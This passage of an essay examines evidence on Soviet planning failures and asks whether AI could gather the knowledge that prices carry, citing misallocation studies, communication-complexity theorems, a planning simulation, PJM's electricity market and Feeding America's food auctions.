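No Soviet computer could have found the best plan for the whole economy, but we can still ask how much such a plan would have been worth. The answer helps us choose among the three views of why planning failed. If planners mainly lacked computing power, we would expect the losses to have come from misallocation, with steel, machines and workers in the wrong places. If incentives were the main problem, we would expect enterprises to have wasted much of what they received, however well planners distributed it. If planners lacked the knowledge that competition reveals, we would expect the economy to have been slow to adopt new methods and products.

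The size of the loss does not clearly favor Glushkov's argument over Mises's, because Mises also expected misallocation. He thought planners without prices could not compare costs. A large loss would therefore fit both arguments, and a small one would count against both.

### Cement in 1936

Soviet writers in the 1930s complained that trains hauled cement on pointless journeys, for example from Volsk to Moscow while Moscow was sending its own cement to Gorky. The economist Alan Abouchar checked whether such cases were typical in *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency*. Using a table of shipments for the first half of 1936, Abouchar set up a linear program to find the least rail freight needed to move the same cement from ten producing regions to 28 consuming regions.

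The best routes would have saved only about 7 percent, or perhaps 5 percent after allowing for customers who needed special grades. The planners had come this close to the best routes three years before Kantorovich published his method. Capitalist industries did no better in similar studies. American coal cost 13 to 25 percent more to transport around 1950 than it would have under the best delivery pattern, and India's cement industry could have saved 6 to 13 percent of its rail transport.

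The program took the location of the plants and the quality of the cement as given, but these caused larger losses than poor routing did. The average haul was about three times as long as before the revolution, and transport made up half the cost of delivered cement. The industry also made a lot of weak cement. Builders need more of it for concrete of the same strength, so the railways had to carry more. Abouchar calculated that a single, higher quality standard would have cut the cost of delivered cement by 14 percent, whereas the best routes would have cut it by about 3.5 percent. To get stronger cement, the industry needed a policy that favoured quality over quantity, which depends more on incentives than on computing.

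### Capital and labour between industries

To measure misallocation across a whole economy, economists estimate how each industry's output depends on its capital and labour. If one more machine would add more output in one industry than in another, moving machines to the first raises total output. Suppose two industries have 100 workers each, and each produces √(machines × workers) units. If one has 80 machines and the other 20, together they produce 134 units. With 50 machines each, they would produce 141. The loss is only 5 percent, although 30 of the 100 machines are in the wrong industry, so a modest loss can mean that a lot of capital is in the wrong industries.

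Murrell (1991), in *Can Neoclassical Economics Underpin the Reform of Centrally Planned Economies?*, surveyed the studies that applied this method to the Soviet Union. In the first, Thornton divided industry into 13 sectors and found that the best distribution of capital and labour would have added 2.9 percent to industrial output in 1960 and 4.15 percent in 1964. Whalley reworked the figures with different assumptions and got a loss as low as 1.5 percent. Desai and Martin (1983), in *Efficiency Loss from Resource Misallocation in Soviet Industry*, used eight branches of industry and found losses that rose over time from 3 or 4 percent to 10 percent.

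Market economies misallocate resources too. The economist Robert Whitesell calculated that matching American efficiency would have raised Soviet output by 2 percent, which Murrell thought far too small a gain to motivate a revolution. *Estimation Of Output Loss From Allocative Inefficiency* (Whitesell and Barreto, 1988) also found only small differences between the two countries across nine sectors from 1960 to 1984. Hungary's potential gain from matching West German efficiency was much larger, at 20 percent. But Hungary's efficiency fell after the 1968 reforms loosened central control, so it is hard to blame planning alone.

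These results count against the view that a better algorithm would have rescued the Soviet economy. A defender of that view can fairly reply that a study of eight or thirteen branches can't detect a factory making the wrong sizes of shoe, and that a shortage of computing power does most harm at that level of detail. A more detailed study supports this reply. According to a literature review on the blog Nintil, Escoe (1996) examined industrial branches within individual Soviet republics and found that enterprises used their inputs fairly well but that the inputs were badly distributed.

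### Waste inside enterprises

Economists measure waste inside an enterprise by comparing its output with the most that any similar enterprise gets from the same inputs. Danilin and colleagues (1985) found that the average Soviet cotton-refining plant in 1974 produced 92.9 percent of what best practice would have yielded. *Technical Efficiency in Crop Production* notes that the plants differed little from one another. Murrell compared this result with scores of 90.4 percent for a sample of American power stations and 71 to 94 percent for ten French industries. In the other studies that Murrell matched by method, neither planned nor market economies were consistently more efficient.

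This result is surprising if incentives were the main problem, because managers would then have hoarded materials and hidden capacity. But the cotton plants were compared only with each other. If the best Soviet plant makes 100 tonnes from inputs that would yield 200 tonnes abroad, a plant that makes 93 tonnes from the same inputs still scores 93 percent. Murrell replies that heavy waste would have produced a wide spread of scores, because waste should vary from plant to plant with such things as a manager's connections and the discipline of the workforce. This is a good argument about waste with local causes, but it does not cover habits that nearly all managers shared, such as keeping spare workers for the month-end rush.

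Brada and King avoided the problem by judging Polish state and private farms against the same best practice, and found little difference in efficiency between them. They concluded that the conditions in which farms operated mattered more than who owned them. This is evidence against the idea that private farms are more efficient simply because their owners have stronger incentives. But it covers only farming, and the private farms operated within the same planned economy as the state farms.

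The Soviet Union looks worse when compared with other countries. In 1980 it used energy equivalent to 0.95 tonnes of oil for every 1,000 dollars of output, according to *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001). Canada, with a similar climate, used 0.74 tonnes, and the average for the rich countries of the OECD was 0.50. By 1988 Canada's figure had fallen to 0.64, while the Soviet figure had risen to 0.99. Some of the gap reflects the Soviet emphasis on heavy industry. But Allen adds that most factories, farms and homes had no meters to show how much energy they used, and that raising energy prices did little to reduce use because many customers had soft budget constraints.

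Enterprises can also score well when planners have given them the wrong inputs, as Brada pointed out in a 1992 article that Nintil discusses. Under the same formula as before, a plant with 40 machines and 10 workers makes 20 units, and so does a plant with 10 machines and 40 workers. Each makes as much as it can with its inputs, and if a machine costs as much as a worker, their costs are equal too. But with 25 machines and 25 workers each, the two plants would make 50 units in total instead of 40.

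### What counted as output

Nearly all these studies rely on Soviet figures, which the Carnegie Endowment (2000) calls deeply flawed, and on Soviet prices, which the state set with little regard for what buyers thought of the goods. As Murrell acknowledges, the studies of misallocation do not measure whether the economy was making the right mix of products. A tin of seaweed that nobody bought still counted as output, so a factory that made such tins without waste would have been rated fully efficient.

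Alec Nove thought the measurements must be missing something. In a 1991 reply to Whitesell, which Nintil quotes, he listed hoarded materials, half-finished buildings and factories that made their own components because they could not rely on suppliers. Between 1971 and 1985 the state invested 590 billion rubles in agriculture, part of it in farm machinery that the economist Yegor Gaidar described as painted scrap iron. The sector's real income in the mid-1980s was no higher than in the early 1970s.

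Whitesell accepted that the economy performed badly, but attributed its good scores for allocating resources to stagnation. A new technology makes the old distribution of machines and workers wrong, and finding a better one takes time. When little changes, even slow planners can get the distribution roughly right. If Whitesell is right, the small losses don't show that Gosplan was good at allocation, because its problem was unusually easy. An AI planner in a fast-changing economy would face a much harder problem, and more computing power might help far more than the Soviet figures suggest.

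### Fast growth, then slow

Allen gives the following average growth rates, in percent a year. Productivity here means the growth not explained by increases in labour, capital and land.

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
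| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Among countries about as poor as the Soviet Union in 1928, only Japan grew faster over the next four decades. Much of the early growth came from correcting one misallocation so large that nobody needed a computer to see it. In 1928 farming employed 87 percent of Soviet workers but produced only 48 percent of output. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024) calculate in *New Russian Economic History* that moving a tenth of the country's workers from farms to industry would have raised output by 34 percent if productivity in each sector had stayed the same.

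Allen used simulations to estimate how much each policy contributed to the boom. With the investment pattern of the 1920s and firms that hired only workers whose output covered their wages, the capital stock outside farming would have reached 163 billion rubles in 1939. Using far more steel and machinery to make more steel and machinery would have raised this to 259 billion. Adding soft budgets, which let firms hire people who would otherwise have been idle, would have brought it to 318 billion. Forcing the peasants into collective farms, a policy that led to famine, added only another 8 percent. In Allen's model, the soft budget constraint that Kornai blamed for waste was therefore useful as long as the country had workers to spare.

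Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, judge Soviet industrialization less favorably than Allen does. They agree that people and capital moved quickly into industry, mainly, they think, because the monopolies and barriers to entry that had held industry back under the tsars were removed. But productivity within both farming and industry was so poor that, as Zhuravskaya and colleagues explain, the economy did no better than if tsarist trends had continued. Both assessments can be right, because Allen compares the Soviet Union with other poor countries, while Cheremukhin and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical Russia in which those trends continued.

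There is less agreement about the slowdown. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), Easterly and Fischer found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested in capital and education. They argued that Soviet industry was bad at substituting machines for people. If a workshop has ten lathes and ten workers, an eleventh lathe adds little unless it lets the workshop manage with fewer workers. So once the spare labour had gone, each new machine added less than the one before.

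The evidence that machines could not easily replace workers in the Soviet economy turned out to be fragile. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare corrected an error in the original paper's statistical model and found that the data could not show how easy this substitution was. Easterly accepted the correction. A new estimate still suggested that substitution was difficult, but it also showed productivity growth falling, contrary to the original paper.

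Allen thinks the machines added little because the leadership put them in the wrong places. In the 1970s it spent heavily on refitting cramped old steelworks, although Gosplan's own studies showed that extra capacity there cost 55 percent more than at new sites. Between 1975 and 1985 the capital stock of the iron and steel industry grew by 55 percent and its output by 10 percent. As the old coalfields were depleted, the state opened new ones in Siberia, and the coal industry's capital grew by 62 percent and its output by 4 percent. Allen concludes that managers broadly did as they were told: "the plans were implemented; the problem was that they did not make sense".

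This looks like large-scale misallocation, though a study of whole branches of industry would miss the choice between an old steelworks and a new one. A good program would have caught the steel mistake, but Gosplan's own studies had already caught it. Soviet leaders developed the Siberian mines because they wanted the country to supply its own raw materials, whereas Japan bought them wherever they were cheapest. A computer told to make the Soviet Union self-sufficient might well have recommended the same mines. It could have shown the leaders how much self-sufficiency was costing, but they would still have had to decide whether it was worth it.

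### New technology

In 1970 the Soviet Union, the United States and Italy cast similar shares of their steel by the continuous method, in which molten metal solidifies as it moves through a machine instead of in separate moulds. By 1987, according to figures from Kornai reproduced by Nintil, the share had grown about fourfold in the Soviet Union, fourteenfold in the United States and more than twentyfold in Italy.

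The American economist Joseph Berliner, whose work Allen summarizes, attributed such delays to how the state paid managers. Their bonuses depended on output, and switching to a new process temporarily slows production. Separate institutes did most of the research, often without asking what factories needed, and when a factory did improve a product, the pricing rules passed most of the benefit to its customers.

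Some evidence doesn't fit the view that Soviet incentives held back innovation. Leary and Thornton found that new steelmaking processes spread more slowly in planned economies, but in their statistical tests the type of economic system did not explain the difference. Engineers at Soviet cement plants experimented a good deal with kilns and chimneys. The incentives that Berliner described had also existed for decades, so they can't by themselves explain why productivity stopped growing around 1970. Allen suspects the arms race, which drew researchers and equipment away from civilian industry. He estimates that without the fall in productivity growth, output would have grown by 4 percent a year in the early 1980s instead of 2 percent. Easterly and Fischer think military spending made only a modest difference.

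### The gap with Japan

According to the figures Allen uses, output per head in 1950 was $2,834 in the Soviet Union and $1,873 in Japan. By 1989 it had risen to $7,078 in the Soviet Union and $17,757 in Japan, although both countries were investing more than a third of their output. If the whole Soviet economy was losing 10 percent to misallocation, the highest estimate for industry, recovering all of it would have raised Soviet output per head to about $7,900, less than half of Japan's.

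A lack of computing power cannot account for most of this gap unless the losses hidden within branches were many times larger than those between them. The same figures are evidence against Mises, whose argument implies that planners without market prices would distribute capital and labour far worse than they seem to have done. Slow improvement is a more plausible explanation because its effects compound. An economy that grows one percentage point more slowly for forty years ends up about a third poorer than it would have been.

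Hayek's followers and Kornai's both expect planned economies to improve slowly, the former because of missing knowledge and the latter because of weak incentives. Most of the record fits both explanations. Continuous casting helps more to distinguish them, because Soviet steelmakers were already using it in 1970 and could watch foreign mills expand it year after year. In this case at least, weak incentives explain the Soviet delay in expanding it better than missing knowledge does.

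## Can AI gather the knowledge that prices carry?

Soviet steelmakers could learn about continuous casting by watching foreign mills, but planners also need facts that only people in a workplace know, such as how badly a building site needs a crane this week. Hayek thought market prices could carry such facts and reports to a central board could not. Economists have since worked out how much information any procedure must collect to allocate goods well, and their results apply to an AI planner as much as to Gosplan.

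### Why a good plan reveals prices

The smallest case has one object and two people who might use it, an example that comes from Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*. Suppose the object is a crane, and building sites A and B each know whether it is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to them. A planner wants to send it where it is worth more. If both sites report their values in full, they send four bits, or four yes-or-no answers. Two bits are enough:

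1. Site A reports "low" if the crane is worth 0 or 1 there, and "high" if it is worth 2 or 3.
2. If A reported "low", B takes the crane unless it is worth 0 to B. If A reported "high", B takes it only if it is worth 3.

Nobody has mentioned a price, but each of the four possible endings implies one. If A reported "low" and B takes the crane, it is worth at most 1 to A and at least 1 to B. At a price of 1, B would be willing to buy it and A would be willing to go without. The other endings imply prices of 0, 2 and 3. When both sites value the crane equally, only a price equal to that value fits. Any procedure therefore needs a different ending for each of the four prices, which takes at least two bits.

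Suppose some set of messages proves that B should have the crane. Take the highest value for A and the lowest value for B that are consistent with those messages. If A's highest were above B's lowest, the crane might belong at A, and the messages would not have proved that B should have it. So A's highest is no more than B's lowest, and any number between them is a price at which B buys and A does not. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that the same holds for much larger problems whenever people know only their own values and the aim is to maximize the total. Even if everybody is honest, anyone who has collected enough information to be sure of the best allocation can also work out prices that support it.

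A planner can satisfy this requirement without a market. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information sits from where computation takes place. In an election, the voters hold the information, but a central commission counts the votes. An AI planner could likewise do all its calculations in one place, as long as it received enough information from the building sites to work out the prices.

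### How many numbers it takes

In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz studied how many numbers it takes to confirm that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Mount and Reiter studied the same question in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1973). Suppose ten people trade three goods. An auctioneer announces prices and a trade for each person, and each person checks only whether that trade is the best they can afford. One good serves as money, so only the other two need prices. Each trade takes two numbers, because the person's budget settles the third, and the tenth person's trade follows from the other nine. The announcement contains 2 + 18 = 20 numbers. With *N* people and *L* goods, it contains *N*(*L* − 1).

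Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that no other procedure can work with fewer numbers than prices do. Their result requires the economy to be convex, which rules out indivisible goods and increasing returns, and it excludes procedures that use tricks such as packing several numbers into the digits of one. James Jordan showed in 1982 that competitive prices are the only method that uses so few numbers and never leaves anyone worse off than before trading. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* extends both results to economies with production. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, points out that the claim about prices is true under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker considers best, and false under others.

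These results support Hayek's view that prices summarize scattered facts compactly. They support Lange nearly as well, because his planning board also communicated through prices. But they don't address much of the two men's disagreement. The count covers only the final announcement, not the rounds of adjustment needed to find it, and it applies only if everyone already knows which goods exist.

Prices are much harder to communicate when goods can't be divided and their value depends on the combination. A pump may be useless without a motor, so a planner needs to know what the pump, the motor and the pair are each worth. *L* items make 2ᴸ − 1 possible packages, which is seven for three items and more than a billion for 30. Nisan and Segal proved that a procedure guaranteed to find the best way to allocate the items must, in general, reveal a price for every package.

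Accepting a less than perfect division does not always reduce the amount of data that bidders must send. Giving all the items to whichever of two bidders values the full set more always achieves at least half of the best possible value. To guarantee anything better with 40 items, the bidders may have to send 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal equated to 164 years of continuous typing. A computer with a gigabit connection could send that in under three minutes. Computers can therefore handle more items than people can, but not many more, because the same guarantee for 100 items could take about three trillion years of transmission.

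Markets face this limit too, and no market quotes a price for every combination of a hundred goods. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect imperfect results from markets as well as planners. It also describes the worst case. One price per item is enough when the items are substitutes for one another, and a few messages can bring the allocation very close to the best when they are identical. Payments of the kind Groves devised can reward honesty while multiplying the communication by at most the number of participants plus one.

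### Predicting instead of asking

All these results assume that the planner starts out not knowing what people want or can do. Nisan and Segal note that if the planner already knows everyone's values, it needs no messages. An AI planner with good records would know some of those values but not all. If it knew from past jobs that the crane was worth 0 or 1 to site A, it could skip the first question and ask B for a single bit. If it also knew that the crane was worth at least 2 to B, it could send the crane to B without asking anybody.

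Planning by prediction saves communication but removes a check on the planner's mistakes. Suppose A's workers hit rock this morning and the crane is now worth 3 to them. A planner that relied on its prediction would send the crane to B and might never discover the mistake, whereas one that announced a price would learn of the change when A offered to pay it. The communication theorems therefore do not rule out planning by prediction, but a planner that uses it has no proof that its allocation is the best.

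How much that matters depends on how quickly circumstances change. The sociologist Olessia Kirtchik asks whether a model built on market data from before 2008 could have predicted the financial crisis. According to the summary in INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026), she argues that AI projects from historical data and does not look for underlying mechanisms. That description is fair for a system that only extrapolates sales, but less so for one that reads the site's drilling report and reasons about how rock will affect the schedule. A sensible AI planner would predict where it was confident and request information where it was not, so it would still need some messages, though fewer than Gosplan did.

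### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled what happens to ownership when AI makes local knowledge easier to move. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort in advance, so how much effort a manager makes depends on how much of the resulting income the manager expects to win in bargaining.

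The model splits the income using the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the three could join the business. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, second after headquarters in a sixth, and before headquarters in half. A manager who joins before headquarters can earn only what the café makes on its own, which is nothing if headquarters owns the café.

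Suppose, with invented figures, that a little more effort by a manager adds 60 dollars to what that café and headquarters can earn together. The model has two other important quantities:

- The coordination gain, λ, is the number of times more that effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of the 60 dollars that the manager could earn without headquarters.

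If the managers own their cafés, each can expect a sixth of 60 plus half of 60α, or 10 + 30α. If headquarters owns both, each can expect a sixth of 60λ, or 10λ. The remaining third is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certainly better above 1.6 and may be better somewhat below it.

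This calculation assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. In Hayek's case it can't, and a café is useless to headquarters without its manager's knowledge. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from the second café, so that part of the bargain has no coordination gain. With λ at 2 and α at 0.2, a manager's incentive in dollars, excluding the constant part, is as follows.

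| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Managers own their cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays with managers | 10 | 16 |
| Knowledge can be transferred | 20 | 16 |

Local ownership is better for any λ while the knowledge stays with the managers, but central ownership becomes better once AI can record and transfer that knowledge.

Headquarters may still be unable to process everything it receives. For *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*, the condition becomes

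λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process all of them, 2.4 if it can process half, and 12 if it can process only ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* because models can take in much longer documents, search large databases and work faster than people.

The model leaves out a difficulty by treating λ as given. Coordination gains are largest where assets depend heavily on one another, as the pump does on the motor, and Nisan and Segal found that in those cases a planner may need a separate value for every combination. A headquarters may therefore need the most information to coordinate well in the cases where coordination would help most.

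### Honest managers and bigger firms

Managers in this model may put in too little effort, but they never lie. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention "incentive misalignment" once, as one reason information gets distorted on its way through a firm, but leave it out of their equations. When knowledge becomes transferable, headquarters receives it complete and accurate. The model leaves out firms like the ones in Kornai's surveys that understated the cost of their projects. It also leaves out managers who keep their best methods off camera because they suspect headquarters will use the recordings to replace them. The model therefore shows what could be gained if AI made knowledge transferable, but not whether people would hand it over.

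Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their evidence mainly from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the economy, firms that invest more in information technology have tended to grow larger.

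These trends fit the model, but they have other possible causes, including the wave of private-equity buyouts that the paper also describes. Most of them began long before the kind of AI the model is about. The paper's closest example to a direct test is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made all the key decisions for a small shop in 2025. The shop failed to make a profit, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect a later version to do much better. All of these firms had outside prices to guide them, which a national planner would lack.

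Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against centralization. A machine on the spot can react faster than one far away, which is useful for a trading program and essential for a rover on Mars. Laws may require a human to make a decision, and people may prefer a human decision even where no law requires it. AI can also spread knowledge outward from the center. If it lets a café manager use everything headquarters knows, an independent café may become viable where only a chain was before.

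### What AI has learned from workers

The case for central control depends on whether AI can capture tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which Brynjolfsson wrote with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The three followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. One would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned the habits of good agents and passed them on to the rest.

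It is good evidence that some tacit knowledge can be passed on, but customer support is a favourable case. The work is done in writing or on recorded calls, and it is soon clear whether the customer's problem is solved. A foundry worker leaves much less of a record. Knowing how a good worker does the job is also different from knowing that a particular machine is idle today, which was the kind of fact Hayek stressed.

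AI can also find patterns that no worker knew, such as signs of fraud in millions of card payments. This counts in favour of an AI planner, because a price can reflect only what buyers and sellers know or guess.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that models trained on past data do well in common situations but can fail in unusual ones, and that doctors kept an advantage in diagnosing rare conditions. An economy produces unusual situations all the time, since no two broken machines or stranded cargoes are quite alike. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as systems gather more data and learn from fewer examples, so it is a weak basis for a permanent objection to planning.

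People who hold a fact sometimes do not realize that it matters. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer regards this as a technical detail, and the managers responsible for privacy never hear of it. Gogoll, whose argument is conceptual and uses no new data, notes that nothing like the price system gathers this sort of knowledge. An AI that read both the code and the privacy policy might notice the conflict, so it could do better than a market here.

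### Tastes and products that do not exist yet

A planner cannot collect preferences that people have not yet formed. Segal observes that people may have to spend time and effort to find out what they want. A family looking for a flat may not know how much a garden is worth to them until they have visited a few flats with and without one. The communication theorems assume instead that people know the value of every package from the start.

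AI might predict the family's choice better than the family could, especially if thousands of similar families have already moved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such predictions to work less well for people with unusual tastes. Visiting flats also changes what people want, so a planner that assigned a flat immediately might choose one to suit a preference that the family was predicted to develop but never had the chance to.

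The theorems also assume a fixed list of goods, so they establish how much a planner must learn to divide those goods but don't cover what to add to the list. A planner would still need trials like Sony's with the Walkman to find out which new products to add.

### An economy that AI makes more complex

Firms would use AI as well as planners. They would use it to design products, rewrite contracts and change suppliers more often, and each of these changes would give a planner more to track. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

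Their own formula shows how it could happen. With 100 assets to coordinate and the capacity to process 50, λ has to exceed about 2.4. If AI raises the capacity to 500 but the economy grows to 1,000 assets, λ still has to exceed 2.4. A planner is better off only if its capacity grows faster than the number of assets it has to coordinate. An AI planner with full control could slow the growth in assets by approving fewer new products, but planning would then be easier partly because less was happening in the economy.

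In a 2023 Project Syndicate reply to "AI socialism", Daron Acemoglu doubts that even an all-powerful language model could handle the kind of knowledge that never enters statistics. The evidence from customer support weakens that claim but does not refute it, because the support agents' knowledge was already in the transcripts.

Acemoglu's other argument does not depend on what AI can learn. A famine killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu maintains that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. A planner that knows more can also take more from people, so better information improves the outcome only if the planner's aims are good.

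Acemoglu is almost as worried about markets. If a few companies supply most AI, a large share of humanity may get its information from the same model. Prices are useful partly because they combine judgments that people reach separately. If every tin trader relied on the same model's forecast of next month's price, the market price would reflect little more than that forecast. Acemoglu therefore wants regulation to keep information decentralized, although people usually use Hayek's argument to oppose regulation.

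### A planner against two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares a planner with markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors and ten regions. In one version of each economy, a planner estimates demand and works out the inputs with the same mathematics as a material balance. In another, 140 firms respond to prices. The third version is a market with smoother price changes and more protection against shortages. A scoring program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, using 25 different sets of weights.

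The planner's average loss over the first ten economies was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the ordinary one. The planner also did best in five more economies, under every set of weights. A program searched for shocks that would make the planner do worse than the improved market and found none. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8 percent of essential demand went unmet under the planner, 67 percent under the improved market and 78 percent under the ordinary one.

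Fernández Salguero warns against taking these results as evidence for planning, because the design favours the planner in several ways:

- The planner uses the production matrix, the table of what each sector needs from the others. Market firms neither use it nor buy inputs from one another.
- The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7 percent, have no firm at all. No firm can enter them, however high the price rises.
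- The planner has a rule that raises essential supplies towards 94 percent of demand where capacity allows, and the scoring program rewards exactly that. The markets have no equivalent, such as emergency reserves.
- The program sets the planner's violations of rights to zero, so the planner cannot lose points for them.

The scoring also counts all of the planner's output as available to final users, although industries use up part of it. The planner won all of another hundred simulations, but these don't strengthen the result because they gave it the same built-in advantages.

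The simulation is least informative about gathering knowledge, because the planner starts with most of what it needs. Its estimates of demand are off by about 3 percent, but it knows the production matrix and every sector's capacity exactly, and it receives an average of the local information that is supposed to be hidden from it. A separate test of honesty penalizes people who exaggerate their needs. It catches 91 percent of them because the auditor already has a fairly accurate signal of what each person needs, which a Groves scheme has to work without.

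Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer contest in which planners and firms face the same limits on inputs and firms can enter empty sectors. Households would know their own needs and firms their own methods, while the planner would see only delayed reports and would have to pay for audits and sensors. Firms could also hide their capacity, which the planner would have to uncover.

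## Where central optimization works today

The designer of a simulated economy can unintentionally bias it towards planners or markets, so working systems are better evidence. Grid operators, charities and retail chains allocate goods centrally every day, and the United States allocated metals this way during the Second World War. What we can learn from these cases about an AI planner depends on who sets the goal, where the figures come from, whether anyone gains by falsifying them, and whether outside markets supply prices.

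### Electricity

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of thirteen American states and Washington, D.C., using mathematics similar to Kantorovich's. It owns no power stations, but station owners tell it how much they can generate and at what price, and PJM decides which stations run. Its goal, according to its manual as quoted in ps-wiki's *Energy Market*, is to meet demand and keep enough power in reserve at the least cost. PJM calculates new prices for each location every five minutes, according to its fact sheet *LMP Supports Competitive Wholesale Power Markets*.

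Suppose, with invented figures, that the west of a region needs 40 megawatt-hours in the next hour and the east needs 100. Western plants can generate as much as anyone wants at $20 a megawatt-hour, and eastern plants can do so at $50. The line between them can carry only 60. If *w* and *e* are the amounts generated in the west and east, the operator has to

minimize 20*w* + 50*e*, subject to *w* + *e* = 140 and *w* − 40 ≤ 60

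If the line had no limit, western plants would supply everybody for $2,800. With the limit, they can generate only 100, so eastern plants have to generate the other 40 and the total cost rises to $4,000.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (megawatt-hours) | 40 | 100 |
| Generation (megawatt-hours) | 100 | 40 |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $20 | $50 |
| Customers pay | $800 | $5,000 |
| Generators receive | $2,000 | $2,000 |

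The price in each place is the shadow price of power there, the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. It is $50 in the east because the line is full and only an eastern plant can supply more. A line that could carry one more megawatt-hour would save $30. Customers pay $1,800 more than generators receive, or $30 for each of the 60 megawatt-hours on the line. PJM's congestion costs were $3.17 billion in 2025.

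PJM sends plants quantities as well as prices, since a plant that just breaks even has no reason to choose the right output. Power stations also have fixed costs, like the foundry in the earlier example. The price of one more megawatt-hour may not cover the cost of starting a station, so PJM makes up the difference with payments called uplift. These came to $764.8 million in 2025, about 1 percent of its total billing.

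The calculation is only as good as the bids. In the example, the east needs its own plants to supply the last 40 megawatt-hours. If one company owned them all and bid $500 instead of $50, the program would accept the bid, and eastern customers would pay $50,000 instead of $5,000.

PJM therefore checks whether it could meet demand without a given supplier and its two largest rivals. If not, PJM can limit the supplier to an offer based on the plant's costs. PJM also runs auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. In the 2026/2027 auction, the whole region failed the same test, so PJM used the lower of the owner's bid and an approved cap for every existing plant, according to its *2026/2027 BRA Report*.

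A separate company, Monitoring Analytics, watches both the bidders and PJM and answers to the federal regulator. In its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a slide presentation, the company rates bidding in the energy market as competitive but says local markets have too few suppliers to be competitive by themselves. It classes $6.35 of the average price of $50.73 as related to market power. Since 2024 the company has also asked PJM to use cost-based offers for every plant that fails the test, but PJM has not agreed. The full written report, *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), adds that another improvement, already approved, cannot work until PJM completes a software upgrade that is years late.

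PJM is much better at running existing power stations than at getting new ones built through its auctions for future years. Monitoring Analytics judged the last three auctions uncompetitive, and the latest fell 6,516.6 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliable supply, mainly because of demand from data centres. New Jersey's investigators concluded in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) that price signals covering a single year don't attract enough investment in new plants.

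PJM also relies on markets it does not run. Gas accounted for $22.21 of the average price in 2025, and plant owners and PJM know what gas costs because companies trade it.

### Food banks

Feeding America, a charity, passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area. That food bank had four to six hours to answer, and a load it refused still counted against it. The formula achieved its aim of distributing food in proportion to need, since a food bank with 1 percent more need got 1.01 percent more food.

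But the centre did not know enough to send the right food. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped to redesign the system, explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. It did not know what was in their warehouses or whether their refrigerators were full. In the standard example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. In a 2015 draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast writes that the charity treated a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of frozen chicken, because it did not know how much food banks preferred one to the other.

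Since 2005 food banks have bid for truckloads of food in an internal currency called shares. Feeding America gives out shares in proportion to need, holds sealed-bid auctions twice a day, and redistributes the spent shares each night by the same rule. Food banks can bid below zero for most kinds of unwanted load, earning shares if they take it. Many directors disliked the idea of a market. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users.

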